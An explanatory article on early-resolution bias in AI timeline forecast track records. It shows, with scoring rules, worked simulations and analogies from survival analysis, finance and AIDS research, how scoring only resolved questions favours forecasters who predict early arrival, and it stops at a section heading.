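# Early-resolution bias in the track records of AI timeline forecasters

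## How forecasts of AI dates are made and when they can be scored

Early-resolution bias distorts the track records of people who forecast when things will happen. It appears when a record counts only the events that have already happened, and it matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because so much of the argument about AI concerns dates. Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast the year in which an AI system will first match human professionals at office work. Ana says 2027, Ben says 2045, and somebody compares their records in 2026. If the milestone arrived that year, Ana missed by one year and Ben by nineteen, so Ana wins. If it has not arrived, the question cannot be scored yet and drops out of the comparison. Ben cannot win until 2036, halfway between the two dates, has passed without the milestone.

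In a published comparison of forecasters' records, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored AI researchers, AI company leaders, superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and himself against 18 months of progress.

A track record that includes only resolved questions, those settled so that forecasts on them can be scored, contains too many events that came early. This makes forecasters who predicted early arrival look better than they should. A fair comparison also has to count the events that have not happened yet. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names this distortion and demonstrates it with a simulation and with real forecasts. The bias affects how forecasters are scored, but it is not evidence about whether AI will arrive early or late, and a forecaster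 who predicts early arrival may well turn out to be right.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast is a single date. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in October 2026, the last of which was "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people do with their minds. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), complains that this prediction comes with no definition, so nobody can be sure what would count as correct. The prediction also leaves out how confident Benaich is.

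Readers can also mistake a detailed scenario for a forecast of a single date. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, has a year in its title. But in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland said its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened, so Kokotajlo thought there was a roughly even chance that events would unfold more slowly than in the scenario.

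Surveys and panels usually report a median with a range. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters every month. In spring 2026 it asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panelists would reach this agreement before 2100. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

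It is easy to lose the "if". Lee, for one, reports the experts' median simply as 2050. Multiplying through by 80% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the even-odds date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers need not multiply neatly.)

Forecasting platforms can collect a full probability distribution over dates. On Metaculus, each forecaster answers a date question by drawing a curve that spreads their probability over the possible dates, often with a share set aside for "later than the end of the range". *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is probably the best-known Metaculus question of this kind. In 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters, its median was 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036.

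A deadline question asks whether something will happen by a set date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes one on whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert put the probability at 60%.

Forecasts that something will not happen before a date tend to come from individual writers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a table of such forecasts since January 2018. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) still lists a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog as "no earlier than" 2048. The table also has "by" dates and a category called "not in my lifetime", which Brooks takes to mean not before 2050.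 He gives no probabilities for any of these entries.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered these from his model's 70% and nearly 90%, which felt too confident. He assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so it would be unfair to count a delay caused by a government slowdown against him.

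This variety makes forecasters hard to compare. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) lines up the dates of several researchers, but it relies on guesswork to give them a common 80% range because they had given different kinds of interval. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, observes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions and rarely update the ones they do make.

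### F(t), the curve behind the forms

All these forms can be expressed in terms of F(t), the probability that a forecaster gives to the event having happened by time t. This cumulative probability can only stay level or rise as t increases. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) uses the same function for floods and machine failures.

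A full distribution gives all of F. A deadline question gives one point on it, such as F(2040) = 0.6 for the mathematics question above. A median is the date at which F reaches 0.5. Halstead gave two points. Brooks's robot dog forecast puts F near zero until 2048 and leaves it unspecified afterwards. If F levels off below 1, the remainder is the chance that the event never happens (or, for the LEAP experts' 80%, that it does not happen before 2100). A bare date gives no value of F unless the reader assumes that the forecaster was certain, in which case F jumps from 0 to 1 on that day.

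### Three ways of scoring

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Scores below are penalties, so lower is better, but Metaculus uses the opposite sign for its log score.

The Brier score, (p − o)², suits deadline questions, where p is the forecast probability of a yes and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that her milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and Ben gives 10%. If it arrives in time, Ana's penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben's is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it does not, Ana's penalty is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.01.

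The log score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On the same question, Ana's penalty is −ln(0.8) = 0.22 if the answer is yes and 1.61 if it is no, while Ben's is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 for a yes and 0.11 for a no. The penalty grows without limit as q approaches zero, so confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong score very badly. For a date question, q becomes the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the date of the event. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over five years has a height of 0.2 per year, so their penalty is 1.61 if the event falls within those years and infinite if it doesn't. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by adding a thin uniform layer to every curve, as its *Scores FAQ* explains.

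The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole of F with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (H(s) − F(s))² ds

Here H(s) is 0 for every time s before the event and 1 from the event onwards. The squared term is the Brier score for the deadline s, as Taggart and colleagues point out, so the CRPS treats a date question as a continuous run of deadline questions and adds up their Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster puts 50% on the first day of 2027 and 50% on the first day of 2031, and the event comes on the first day of 2029. F is 0.5 for the four years between the two forecast dates, so the squared gap is (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 before the event and (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 after it. Over four years, that gives a CRPS of 1 year. For a single date taken as certain, the CRPS is the time between the forecast date and the event, which is why Ana's error was one year and Ben's was nineteen.

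The log score and the CRPS give very different results for the same example. The forecaster had given 2029 no chance, so the log score would be infinitely bad. The CRPS is 1, the same as if the event had happened on one of the two favoured days. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) raises this as a concern, because the CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of a forecast however little probability the forecaster put there. The paper recommends always including the log score. Others may like that the CRPS gives credit for a near miss. The choice of rule can therefore change which of two imperfect forecasters ranks higher, even when every event has been settled.

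### What "proper" means

All three rules are proper, which means that a forecaster who believes F can't get a better expected score under F by reporting something else. A rule is strictly proper if reporting anything else gives a worse expected score. The 2025 review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* lists all three as strictly proper.

A scoring rule can easily fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability placed on whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecaster answers 17% and earns 0.72 points on average, while a forecaster who answers 5% without believing it earns 0.80. The log score favors the honest forecaster, whose average penalty is 0.45, compared with 0.54 for the other.

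A scoring rule that is not proper can favor date forecasts that are systematically too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and scored several invented forecasters on them. One forecaster had the best information and used it correctly, while another had the same information but systematically predicted failure too soon. The correct forecaster did better on the continuous ranked probability score (0.495 against 0.576, where lower is better) and on the log score. The too-early forecaster came first under a linear version of the points rule, which is not proper.

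A proper rule also requires that the outcome not affect which forecasts count. Metaculus illustrates this with a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only when 2030 arrives. If the platform averaged each person's score only over the days until the question resolved, forecasters could improve their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. It therefore counts the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as zeros. Scoring only the resolved questions in a whole record is the equivalent mistake, and Taggart and colleagues find that this can distort the ranking even under the CRPS.

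### Events that have not happened yet

Lehmann separates scheduled events, such as elections, from unscheduled ones, such as earthquakes and technological milestones, which could happen at more than one time. A question about an unscheduled event still needs a scheduled resolution date, by which someone must settle it even if the event has not happened. That date can be far off. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake forecasts for California that run until 2038. Metaculus lists 24 December 2199 as the scheduled resolution date for its question on general AI.

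Before a forecast's date arrives, whether it can be scored as right or wrong depends on its wording. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks counts a "by 2018" statement as right if the event happened in 2018, and a "no earlier than 2019" statement as right if 2018 ended without it. A "by" statement can therefore be scored as right early, if the event happens before the date. A "no earlier than" statement can be scored early only as wrong, because it can't be confirmed until its date arrives.

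Scorers must decide how to treat questions that are still open, a problem that also arises in estimating how long people live. In 2015 a graph of musicians' average age at death spread on social media. The average was about 30 for rap and hip-hop musicians, half the age for most other genres. Calling Bullshit's *Musicians and mortality* explains that this figure was misleadingly low because those genres were less than 40 years old and most of their stars were still alive, so only those who had died young could appear in the graph. Dianna Kenny, who conducted the study, had explained this in her article, but people shared the graph without the text.

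In a hypothetical group of five musicians from a young genre, three died at 25, 30 and 35, and two are alive at 45 and 50. A researcher who includes the survivors, marked "at least 45" and "at least 50", has two right-censored cases, meaning that their ages at death are unknown but cannot be lower than their current ages. The average lifespan of the five must then be at least 37. A researcher who uses only death notices misses the survivors and gets an average of 30. This sample is truncated, because it leaves out the cases that have not happened yet. Calling Bullshit describes the graph as right-censored, but a graph of the dead alone is truncated in this sense. The parallel with forecasting is imperfect because, as Lehmann notes, survival studies follow a population, whereas forecasts can concern completely unrelated events.

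For an AI milestone, the counterpart of "today" is the evaluation date, when somebody compiles and scores the record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small public scorecard, had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and left the other six out of its hit rate of one in five. That omission is fairly harmless because all five settled forecasts had deadlines of 2025 or earlier, so they would have been on the list whether or not they came true. Omissions can bias a list of date questions that had resolved by 2026, because it includes only milestones that had arrived by then. If the milestone Ana and Ben disagree about is still to come, the list leaves it out.

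## Why scoring only resolved questions favours early forecasts

A list of resolved questions leaves out only milestones that arrive late, and leaving them out changes which forecast scores best. Invented questions show this most clearly because the correct forecast is known for certain.

### A hundred questions, scored after ten years

Suppose 100 questions open on the same day, each about the date of a different, independent event. Each event has a constant hazard, meaning that if it has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year is always about 5%. The mean wait is therefore 20 years.

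Cara knows all this and forecasts a mean wait of 20 years for every question. Ana, who leans early, forecasts a mean of 5 years, and Ben, who leans late, forecasts 40. All three assume a constant hazard, so their forecasts differ only in the mean. Somebody scores the record after 10 years.

If the mean wait is m years, the probability that an event has happened within t years is F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m). The true mean is 20 years, so the expected share of events that have happened after 10 years is 1 − e^(−10/20) = 0.39347. By then, about 39 of the 100 questions have resolved and 61 are still open.

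The 39 events took 4.59 years on average. No event that took more than 10 years can be among them, and slightly more of them fall in the first half of the decade than in the second, because more questions were still open then. The calculation is

average wait of the resolved questions = 20 − 10 × 0.60653/0.39347 = 4.585 years,

where 0.60653 is the share still open.

For a constant hazard, the height of the probability curve at time t is (1/m)e^(−t/m), so the log score's penalty is ln m + t/m. Averaged over the resolved questions, it comes to ln m + 4.585/m:

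- Ana: ln 5 + 4.585/5 = 2.53
- Cara: ln 20 + 4.585/20 = 3.22
- Ben: ln 40 + 4.585/40 = 3.80

Lower scores are better, so Ana comes first even though her mean was four times too short, and Cara, who had the process exactly right, scores much worse.

The 61 open questions can also be scored, because each forecaster's distribution gives a probability that a question would stay open for ten years. That probability is 1 − F(10) = e^(−10/m), so the penalty is 10/m. Ana's probability was only 14%, which gives her a penalty of 2. Cara's was 61% and Ben's was 78%, for penalties of 0.5 and 0.25. Weighting the resolved and open questions by their shares gives Ana an average penalty of 0.393 × 2.53 + 0.607 × 2 = 2.21 per question. The last column below shows this average for each forecaster.

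| Forecaster | Mean wait forecast | Penalty per resolved question | Penalty per open question | Penalty per question, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 years | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.21 |
| Cara | 20 years | 3.22 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| Ben | 40 years | 3.80 | 0.25 | 1.65 |

When the open questions are scored too, Cara comes first and Ana last. Ana's curve implied that about 86 of the 100 events would happen within ten years, Cara's implied 39 and Ben's 22. The best evidence in the record for telling the three apart is that 39 of the 100 happened, and a table of resolved questions leaves this out. The open questions also make it possible to recover the true mean wait. The waits total about 180 years for the resolved questions and about 607 for the open ones. Dividing the combined 787 years by 39.3 events gives a mean of 20 years per event.

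These scores are averages over many repetitions. In a single batch of 100 questions, there is about a one-in-thirty chance that 30 or fewer events happen, in which case Ben scores slightly better than Cara even in the full comparison. For Ana to beat Cara, 69 or more events would have to happen, which is close to impossible if Cara is right.

Cara still scores worse than Ana under the continuous ranked probability score when only resolved questions count. The score averages 1.75 years for Ana, 6.72 for Cara and 16.1 for Ben.

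### The general result

The same thing happens with any proper scoring rule and any pattern of waiting times. Let G(t) be the true probability that the event has happened by time t, and let g(t) be the corresponding density, the height of the true curve at t. A forecaster reports F and receives the penalty S(F, t) when the event comes at t. If the scorer counts only events that came by the evaluation date c, the expected penalty is

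∫₀ᶜ S(F, t) · g(t)/G(c) dt.

The fraction g(t)/G(c) is a probability density in its own right. It gives the chance of each date for an event that is known to have happened by c. The integral is therefore the expected score of F in a world where dates follow that conditional distribution. Because the rule is proper, the best possible report is that same distribution:

F*(t) = G(t)/G(c) up to the evaluation date, and 1 from then on.

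Since G(c) is less than 1, dividing by it raises the curve. The winning forecast is therefore earlier than the truth, and it gives the event a 100% chance of happening by the evaluation date. In the example, the true probability is 22% by year five and 39% by year ten, while the winning forecast gives 56% and 100%. A forecaster who reported the winning forecast would get a penalty of 2.29 on the resolved questions, lower even than Ana's. They would also have given a 100% chance to 61 events that did not happen by year ten, for which the log score's penalty is infinite.

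Taggart and colleagues make the same point with simulated product failures. When only failures in the first four months counted, the forecaster who systematically predicted failure too soon overtook the correct forecaster (0.237 against 0.315).

The formula gives the best report, but not every early forecast beats an accurate one. A forecaster in the example with a mean of one year would score 4.59 on the resolved questions and lose to Cara. However, any constant-hazard forecast with a mean between about 1.7 and 20 years beats hers. Someone who expected these events to take two years, a tenth of the true figure, would therefore score better than Cara, whose forecast was correct.

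### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Under the log score, the gap between the winning forecast and the truth is −ln G(c), where G(c) is the share of events that should have happened by the evaluation date. After two years, when fewer than 10 of the 100 questions have resolved, the gap is 2.35. It falls to 0.93 after ten years, with 39 resolved, to 0.46 after 20 years, with 63 resolved, and to 0.05 after 60 years, with 95 resolved.

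The bias depends on how long the events typically take relative to the age of the record. A list of events that typically take five years is as biased after two and a half years as Cara's questions are after ten. The bias fades slowly. Ana stays ahead of Cara on resolved questions for nearly 23 years, until about 68 of the 100 events have happened.

Most real records are more biased than this one, because people keep adding questions. If the 100 questions had opened at a steady rate over the ten years, their average age at scoring would be five years. Only about 21 would have resolved, after 3.1 years on average. The bias never goes away on a platform that keeps opening long-range questions, because some of them are always new.

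When a list mixes quick and slow events, the resolved questions are a poor guide to the longest-range forecasts. If 50 events have a mean wait of 5 years and another 50 have a mean wait of 50 years, about 43 of the quick events and 9 of the slow ones will have happened after ten years. The gap is 0.15 for the quick events and 1.71 for the slow ones.

The bias disappears once every event has happened, or if the scorer chooses questions independently of when their events occurred. It also shrinks when dates are predictable. A forecaster who can date each event to within a few months will have put nearly all her probability before the evaluation date for events that have happened, and almost none before it for events that have not. Conditioning on the event having happened then barely changes her forecast. AI milestones are much harder to predict, and the LEAP experts' 25% and 75% dates for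 AGI are 26 years apart.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Statisticians knew a more general version of this problem well before anyone applied it to AI. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) discusses what happens when the public judges forecasters only after extreme events. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers sought out the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though a higher court later acquitted the scientists. If people check forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Bernoulli argued in 1713 that even the most foolish prediction may win praise when a rare event happens to occur.

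Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 numbers and compared two forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything about each number that could be known in advance. The "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, a large error given that most of the numbers fell between −2 and 2. Over all 10,000 numbers, the perfect forecaster had the better continuous ranked probability score, 0.46 against the extremist's 2.05 (lower is better). On the largest 5% of the numbers alone, the extremist did better, with 0.79 against the perfect forecaster's 0.96. The ranking by log score also reversed, with the perfect forecaster scoring 1.22 against the extremist's 5.90 on all the numbers but 2.30 against 1.88 on the largest 5%.

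They found the same kind of reversal with four real economic models of US growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did poorly on the roughly 10% of quarters with unusually low growth or high inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models even appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of their skill.

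The mathematics behind this comes from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. As Lerch and colleagues present it, multiplying a proper score by a weight w(t) that varies with the outcome makes the score improper. The best report becomes the true density times the weight, rescaled so that it adds up to 1:

f*(t) = w(t)g(t) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

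Scoring only resolved questions sets w to 1 up to the evaluation date and 0 afterwards, so f* is the conditional distribution derived above. Scorers who do this give weight to early outcomes, usually without choosing to, much as newspapers that revisit forecasts only after a crash give weight to extreme outcomes.

Sorting forecasts by outcome can bias ordinary evaluations as well as those of extreme events. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead. For Cara, that would mean taking all the questions she gave a 39% chance of resolving within ten years and checking whether about 39% of them did.

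Forecasters may also respond to being judged in this way. Hoga and Lehmann (*Time preference effects in forecasting*, 2026) point out that credit for a forecast usually comes when the event happens, and that people prefer credit sooner. An early event therefore counts for more to the forecaster than a late one, which has the same effect as a weight that declines over time. If Cara discounted future credit at 5% a year, she would do best to report a mean wait of 10 years when she believed it was 20.

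To look for this in practice, they compared yes-or-no questions on Metaculus about scheduled and unscheduled events. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the unscheduled ones 17.1%. The difference remained after they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters only with their own forecasts. Strategy may not explain all of it, since people who overestimate how soon things will change would produce a similar difference.

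Hoga and Lehmann removed every question that might still have been open when they collected the data, so selection cannot explain the result. The forecasts were too high. This makes early-resolution bias more troublesome, because a record of resolved questions can hide this error, which forecasters have an incentive to make.

### Missing funds and missing patients

A similar mistake is well known in finance. In the early 1990s, there was evidence that mutual funds with good past returns also had good future returns, which looked like skill. Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that a sample containing only surviving funds can produce this pattern even when past returns predict nothing, and that the effect could be strong enough to account for the evidence. *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence* explains that the pattern arises because funds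 that do badly close and funds differ in how much their returns vary.

Suppose eight funds have managers with no skill. Each year, four of the funds gain or lose 20% with equal probability, and the other four gain or lose 2%. Any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, an average of one risky fund survives, having gained 20% both years. A researcher who looks only at the survivors finds that the best fund of the first year was also the best of the second.

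Selection can also bias results in the opposite direction. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* reports that among actual funds, restricting the sample to survivors made performance look less persistent than it was in the full sample. The direction of the bias depends on the rule that removes cases, and scoring only resolved date questions favours early forecasts.

The closest parallel comes from the first years of the AIDS epidemic. Researchers wanted to know the incubation period, the time from HIV infection to AIDS, partly so they could estimate from the number of AIDS cases how many people carried the virus. Patients infected by a blood transfusion were especially useful because the date of infection was clear. But researchers learned of these patients only after they developed AIDS. The US data cover 295 people, all diagnosed between 1982 and 1986, according to *Robust inverse probability weighted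 estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression*.

This sample is truncated, like the list of dead musicians. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to statistical software for truncated data, notes that the longest incubation period that could appear for infections from 1983 onwards was three and a half years. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, explain that this kind of truncation arises whenever a person enters a study at the second of two events and the researcher then looks back to find the date of the first.

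Estimates of the AIDS incubation period from this time differed greatly. Medley, Anderson, Cox and colleagues (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cite one statistical analysis with a mean of 4.5 years and wide confidence limits, and a rougher one with a mean of 15. Their own analysis gave 8.23 years for adults. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, traced the difficulty to the use of samples that include only people who have already fallen ill. Without further assumptions, such samples make it hard to estimate either how many people carry the virus or how long it typically takes them to fall ill.

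If the true mean wait for the 100 questions were 100 years instead of 20, the events that happened within ten years would have taken 4.92 years on average instead of 4.59. A few dozen cases are too few to reliably tell those averages apart. The number of events is far more informative, because about 10 of the 100 would have happened instead of 39. Epidemiologists could not use that comparison directly because they did not know how many people had caught the virus. A forecasting platform can avoid this problem by keeping the full list of questions it opened.

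People who reconstruct questions from news reports are closer to the epidemiologists' position. Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters often do this, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes. They take a recent report, write a question that somebody could have asked a year earlier, and check whether the system answers it correctly. Because they start from news reports, they can write few questions about events that have not happened yet. In one such dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions were about events that had resolved "early", so answering them took no forecasting.

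### Whether early events count against late forecasters

A reader may think this is too lenient on forecasters who predicted late dates. If Ben thought an event would probably take decades and it took three years, surely he was more wrong than Ana, however the other questions resolve.

The early event does count against Ben. The standard way to measure how much is to compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. At year three, Ana's curve is 2.55 times as high as Cara's, so an event then favours Ana over Cara by 2.55 to 1. It favours Ana over Ben by nearly 5 to 1. Ignoring such events when scoring forecasters would also be a mistake.

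The same calculation applies to a question that is still open after ten years. Cara gave that outcome a 61% chance and Ana 14%, so each open question is evidence for Cara at odds of about 4.5 to 1. This comparison is as valid as the first, because both use the forecasters' own stated probabilities. Scoring only resolved questions is a mistake because it leaves out the evidence from open ones. In the example, 39 questions resolve and 61 stay open, and each open question is stronger evidence than each resolved one.

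The balance is less obvious early in a record. After one year, about five events have happened, and each favours Ana over Cara by roughly 3.7 to 1. Each of the 95 open questions favours Cara by only 1.16 to 1, but multiplying the ratios for all the questions gives more than 2,000 to 1 in Cara's favour. Someone watching the events as they come in would notice five successes for Ana and little for Cara.

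Lehmann gives the example of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes, which reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the California earthquake forecast had put the 30-year chance of a quake above 6.7 at less than 10%. This alone doesn't show that the forecast was too low, because a seismologist who correctly assigns a 10% chance to each of 100 areas should expect about ten of them to have such a quake. Whether it was too low depends on how many other areas had similar odds and no such quake.

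A later forecaster can still lose when non-events are counted. Ben expected 22 events in ten years and 39 happened, so he rightly ranks behind Cara when every question is included. If 70 of the 100 events had happened in that time, the best estimate of the mean wait would have been around eight years, and Ana would have beaten Cara on the full set of questions. Open questions also give a late forecaster little help if the earlier forecasters expected them to stay open too. If Ana and Ben both think a milestone has a 2% chance of arriving by 2026, we learn nothing about which of them is right when it hasn't arrived by then.

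The 100 events in the example were independent, so their probabilities could be multiplied. Real AI milestones share causes, such as spending on computing power and advances in training methods, and a single advance can bring several milestones forward at once. Ten early arrivals may therefore amount to little more than one surprise, and a single bottleneck may account for ten delays.

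## How the form of a forecast decides which way the record leans

Ana beats Cara on resolved questions because those questions ask for dates, and a date question enters the record only once its event has happened. Other forms of forecast enter under other conditions, some of which also favour people who expect early arrival, while others favour nobody. One common kind of list consists mostly of failed forecasts of early arrival.

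To find the direction of the bias for a given question, a scorer can check whether the question would have resolved by the evaluation date if the event had happened, and whether it would have resolved if the event had not happened. If both outcomes would have resolved the question by then, its inclusion in the record does not depend on the outcome, and it adds no bias. If only one outcome would have resolved it, questions of that kind enter the record only with that outcome, which favors forecasters who thought it likely.

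| Form of forecast | If the decisive event has happened by the evaluation date | If it has not | Whom the settled questions favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date question: "When will X happen?" | Settled | Open | People who gave early dates |
| Deadline question, date passed: "Will X happen by the end of 2025?" | Settled | Settled as no | Nobody |
| Deadline question, date ahead: "Will X happen by the end of 2040?" | Settled as yes | Open | People who gave high probabilities |
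| "X will not happen before 2040" | Refuted | Open | People who disagreed |
| Best score by a date still ahead | Proved too low, once the best score passes the forecast | Open | People who gave high scores |
| Question that can only be ruled out early | Settled as no | Open | People who gave low probabilities |

### Deadlines and sceptical forecasts

A question on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 had an answer by 1 January 2026, whether or not an AI had won. Scoring every question of this kind treats forecasters who expected the milestone early the same as those who expected it late.

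A question with a deadline still ahead behaves like a date question, because it can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Metaculus once asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026. They took it in August 2021, so the question was in the data that Lehmann collected in August 2024. If they had failed, the question would still have been open and missing from his data. Of the 2,018 questions he had, 35 had deadlines still ahead, and all 35 had resolved yes. A forecaster who gave each of them 10% would get a Brier penalty of 0.81 every time, even if a tenth of all her 10% forecasts came true.

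Sceptics who say "not before 2040" are in an even worse position, because until 2040 a scorer can only mark them wrong. Suppose a sceptic makes 20 such forecasts in 2026 and is well calibrated in giving each a 90% chance of being right. About two will fail. If the first fails in 2033, her record of resolved forecasts will contain only failures from then until 2040.

Brooks, for example, forecast that a permanent human colony on Mars would come no earlier than 2036, and he guesses that he will be able to mark this correct in that year. But in summer 2026 he settled seven forecasts before their dates. Six were "no earlier than" forecasts that he marked correct, including one that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Settling that one early was safe, because electric cars had made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025.

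Settling forecasts before their deadlines spares a sceptic years of recorded losses, but it relies on the sceptic's own judgement. A sceptic who settled likely successes early and let likely failures wait would tilt the record in his own favour. Brooks left open his forecast that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031, although he thinks it is in "grave danger". But the seventh forecast he settled early was a failure, as he had expected frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026.

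A better protection for Brooks is that his 2018 table included many dates in the early 2020s, which produced successes as well as failures while the distant forecasts stayed open. He judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that his forecasts had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

### Forecasts of the best score so far

Many AI forecasts give a number instead of a date, such as the best score that any model will have reached on a benchmark by the end of the year. The best score so far is a running maximum, which can rise but not fall. If it passes the forecast in June, the forecast was too low. If it is below the forecast then, nobody can yet say the forecast was too high, because six months remain.

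Suppose the best score on each of 100 independent tests is 40 points in January. In each half of the year, the score stays the same with probability 1/2, rises by 10 points with probability 1/4, or rises by 30 points with probability 1/4. Dana forecasts that the best score on every test will be 55 at the end of December. This is a correct median, because each score has an even chance of finishing above 55.

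By the end of June, about 25 tests have reached 70, another 25 have reached 50, and 50 are still at 40. Someone who scores Dana's forecasts then finds 25 that were too low and none that were too high, and may well conclude that she underestimated AI progress. By the end of December, 50 tests have finished above her forecast and 50 below. Of the 75 that were undecided in June, 50 finished below it.

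Finn forecasts 75 for each of 100 tests. In June his record shows no misses, because no test has passed 70. In December, about 81 of his forecasts turn out to be too high.

The cause is the same as for deadline questions. Dana's forecast can be split into deadline questions, one for each score: will the best score pass 50 by December, will it pass 51, and so on. Before December, these questions can only resolve yes. More generally, Hoga and Lehmann expect any statement that can be proved right earlier than it can be proved wrong to distort forecasters' incentives.

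For a quantity that can only fall, the direction reverses. The lowest price so far for a given level of AI performance can prove a forecast too high before its date, but not too low. A quantity that can move both ways, such as a company's annual revenue, may pass a December forecast in July and then drop back, so strictly speaking the forecast isn't settled until December. These distinctions matter for the end-of-2026 forecasts that Todd and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra scored before the year was over.

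### Questions that can be ruled out early

Some questions can resolve early only as no. Hoga and Lehmann give the example of a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. The second game can settle the question of whether Alice will win the match only as yes, and the question of whether Bob will win only as no. A record compiled after the second game would therefore favour high probabilities on the first question and low probabilities on the second.

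Of 2,005 yes-or-no Metaculus questions sorted by hand, 775 concerned events with a fixed date. Another 798 could resolve early only as yes, and 197 only as no. The remaining 235 were ambiguous, often because they could resolve early either way. Because there were about four times as many "early yes" questions as "early no" questions, the two biases are unlikely to cancel out in a mixed record.

Asking the negative of a question reverses the direction of the bias but doesn't change which forecaster benefits. Suppose Ana gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and Ben gives it 10%. If it arrives in 2027, the question resolves early as yes and Ana scores better. If the question had instead been whether 2030 would end without the milestone, Ana would have said 20% and Ben 90%. The arrival in 2027 would then have resolved the question early as no, and Ana would still have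 scored better.

Early resolution helps a late forecaster only when something can rule out the milestone. This happens with projects that depend on a few companies. Brooks had forecast that Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at very high speed, would not run a regular service between two cities before 2050. He marked this correct when the last Hyperloop company went out of business. Similarly, his suborbital forecast failed early because one of the only two companies in that market announced a two-year pause. It is hard to imagine an equivalent for AGI, because one laboratory closing would not show that nobody else will build it by 2040.

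When a question can resolve early as either yes or no, the direction of the bias may be unclear. Hoga and Lehmann's example is whether a particular person will become the next head of a company, which an early appointment could confirm and the candidate's death could rule out. A question about whether a particular company will be the first to build an Automated Coder can also resolve either way at any time, but only once some company has succeeded. Any such questions settled by 2028 would therefore come from worlds in which the Automated Coder arrived quickly, where companies that were ahead at the start probably have an advantage.

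### Why bold claims fail first

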